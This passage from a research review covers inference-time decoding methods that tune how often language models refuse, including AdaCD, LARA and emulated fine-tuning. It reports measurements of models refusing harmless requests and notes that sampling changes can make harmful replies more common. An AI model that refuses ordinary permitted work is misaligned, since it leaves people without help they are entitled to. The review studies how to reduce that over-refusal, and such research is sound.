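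AdaCD therefore adjusts its intervention to each request. It uses the model's own predictions to estimate whether a refusal is appropriate, then raises or lowers the probability of refusing. On average over the three models, this lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests by about 10 percentage points, while the rate for harmful ones stayed above 99 per cent.

Context matters even more when a request includes a picture. "How do I run faster?" is harmless with a photograph of a park but dangerous with one of a cliff edge. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to judge the question and the picture together. Depending on the result, the program raises or lowers the probability of a refusal during the first few tokens. On four models, this method balanced refusing unsafe requests and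 answering harmless ones better than the alternatives did. One alternative, adding safety instructions to the prompt, often caught more unsafe requests but also refused many more harmless ones. If the judging model is wrong, the program shifts the probability of a refusal in the wrong direction.

### Setting the weight from a limit on harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, propose LARA, which calculates the safety weight from a limit on average harm. A reward model scores each response for helpfulness and a cost model scores it for harmfulness. The program combines them as

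net reward = reward − κ · cost

where κ is the weight on harm (λ in the paper). The ideal distribution is again a tilted one, proportional to π_ref · exp( net reward / β ). As κ rises, the mean cost falls at the rate Var(cost)/β, averaged over prompts. This is the earlier result for the mean log-ratio with the sign reversed. Because a higher κ never raises the mean cost, a simple search can find the smallest value that meets the limit, using a small set of prompts and several sampled responses to each.

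LARA applies the same κ to every prompt, but the penalty depends on how harmful each response is. If all the responses to a harmless question have the same cost, the penalty cancels out when the probabilities are normalised, and the answers stay as varied as before. Over-refusal can still occur if the cost model assigns a high cost to a harmless answer. The limit applies only to the average across prompts, so some prompts can exceed it if others stay well below.

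For Llama-3.2-3B, the calculated κ was 0.6. With best-of-n sampling, smaller values let harm exceed the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. At κ = 2.0, helpfulness fell clearly and harm fell only marginally, as measured by automatic scoring models. The calculation applies to methods that score complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues describe it as a heuristic for methods that steer one token at a time.

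GPT-4o-mini gave the best-of-n responses nearly the same scores at κ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the automatic scoring models. The similar scores could also mean that users would notice little difference between the weights.

### Trading helpfulness against harmlessness

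LARA keeps the weight on helpfulness fixed and varies the penalty for harm. An earlier experiment shifted weight from one to the other. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, trained two copies of Llama-2-7B with DPO, one only for helpfulness and one only for harmlessness. During generation, the program combined their log-ratios to the base model:

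log-probability = log p_base + s · r_help + (1 − s) · r_safe + constant

Varying s between 0 and 1 produced a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, without retraining the models for each balance. Mitchell and colleagues then added the same log-ratios to the predictions of a 70-billion-parameter base model, which gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness.

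This "emulated fine-tuning" lets developers adjust safety while a model is running. Because neither weight exceeds 1, the method mixes two trained behaviours without amplifying either. Raising the weight on harmlessness also lowers the weight on helpfulness, so the experiment cannot isolate how more safety affects the range of answers.

### How varied the remaining answers are

Banerjee and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and the study of requests with pictures measured refusals of harmless requests. The tests of ROSE, adversarial contrastive decoding, LARA and emulated fine-tuning measured safety and usefulness. None of these experiments measured how much the remaining answers to a single prompt differ. The tests of ROSE and adversarial contrastive decoding could not have, because they used no random sampling.

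Methods that act only on the first few tokens may preserve much of the variety, because once a reply has begun as an answer rather than a refusal, the original model writes the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) finds that most of the KL divergence produced by safety training is also in the first few tokens, so even a contrast applied to every token might have little effect after those. But the first few tokens can determine what follows, and Xu and colleagues warn that replies may lack diversity if SafeDecoding chooses from too few candidate tokens.

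The closest evidence on the variety of answers comes from models that simulate people's survey answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compares two models with versions whose safety training had been undone, using the ratio of normal variation in answers that each model preserves. Undoing the safety training raised the ratio from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3, so safety training does not always make answers less varied. The comparison does not involve a decoding weight, and it concerns differences between simulated people rather than repeated answers to one prompt.

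Raising the temperature might restore some variety, but it can also make the model less safe. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes to sampling settings such as temperature made harmful replies substantially more common. A developer who raises both the safety weight and the temperature therefore has to recheck how often the model refuses harmful requests, as well as measure how varied its answers to harmless ones are.
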